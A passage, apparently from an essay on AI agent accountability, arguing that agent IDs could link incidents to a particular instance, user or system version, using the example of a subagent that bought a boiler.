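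People would also need a way to connect one unit to another. Chan and colleagues' IDs could provide it, because they can link to incidents involving one instance, one user, one version of a system or every version. A security team could block the instance that bought the boiler, a judge could ask who its user was, and a researcher could look for similar purchases by the same version. They would have to agree on how to record the links, but not on how many agents there were. The two companies in the boiler story would also have to agree on how to record them, because the purchase can't be traced past the subagent if its maker doesn't record which assistant started it.
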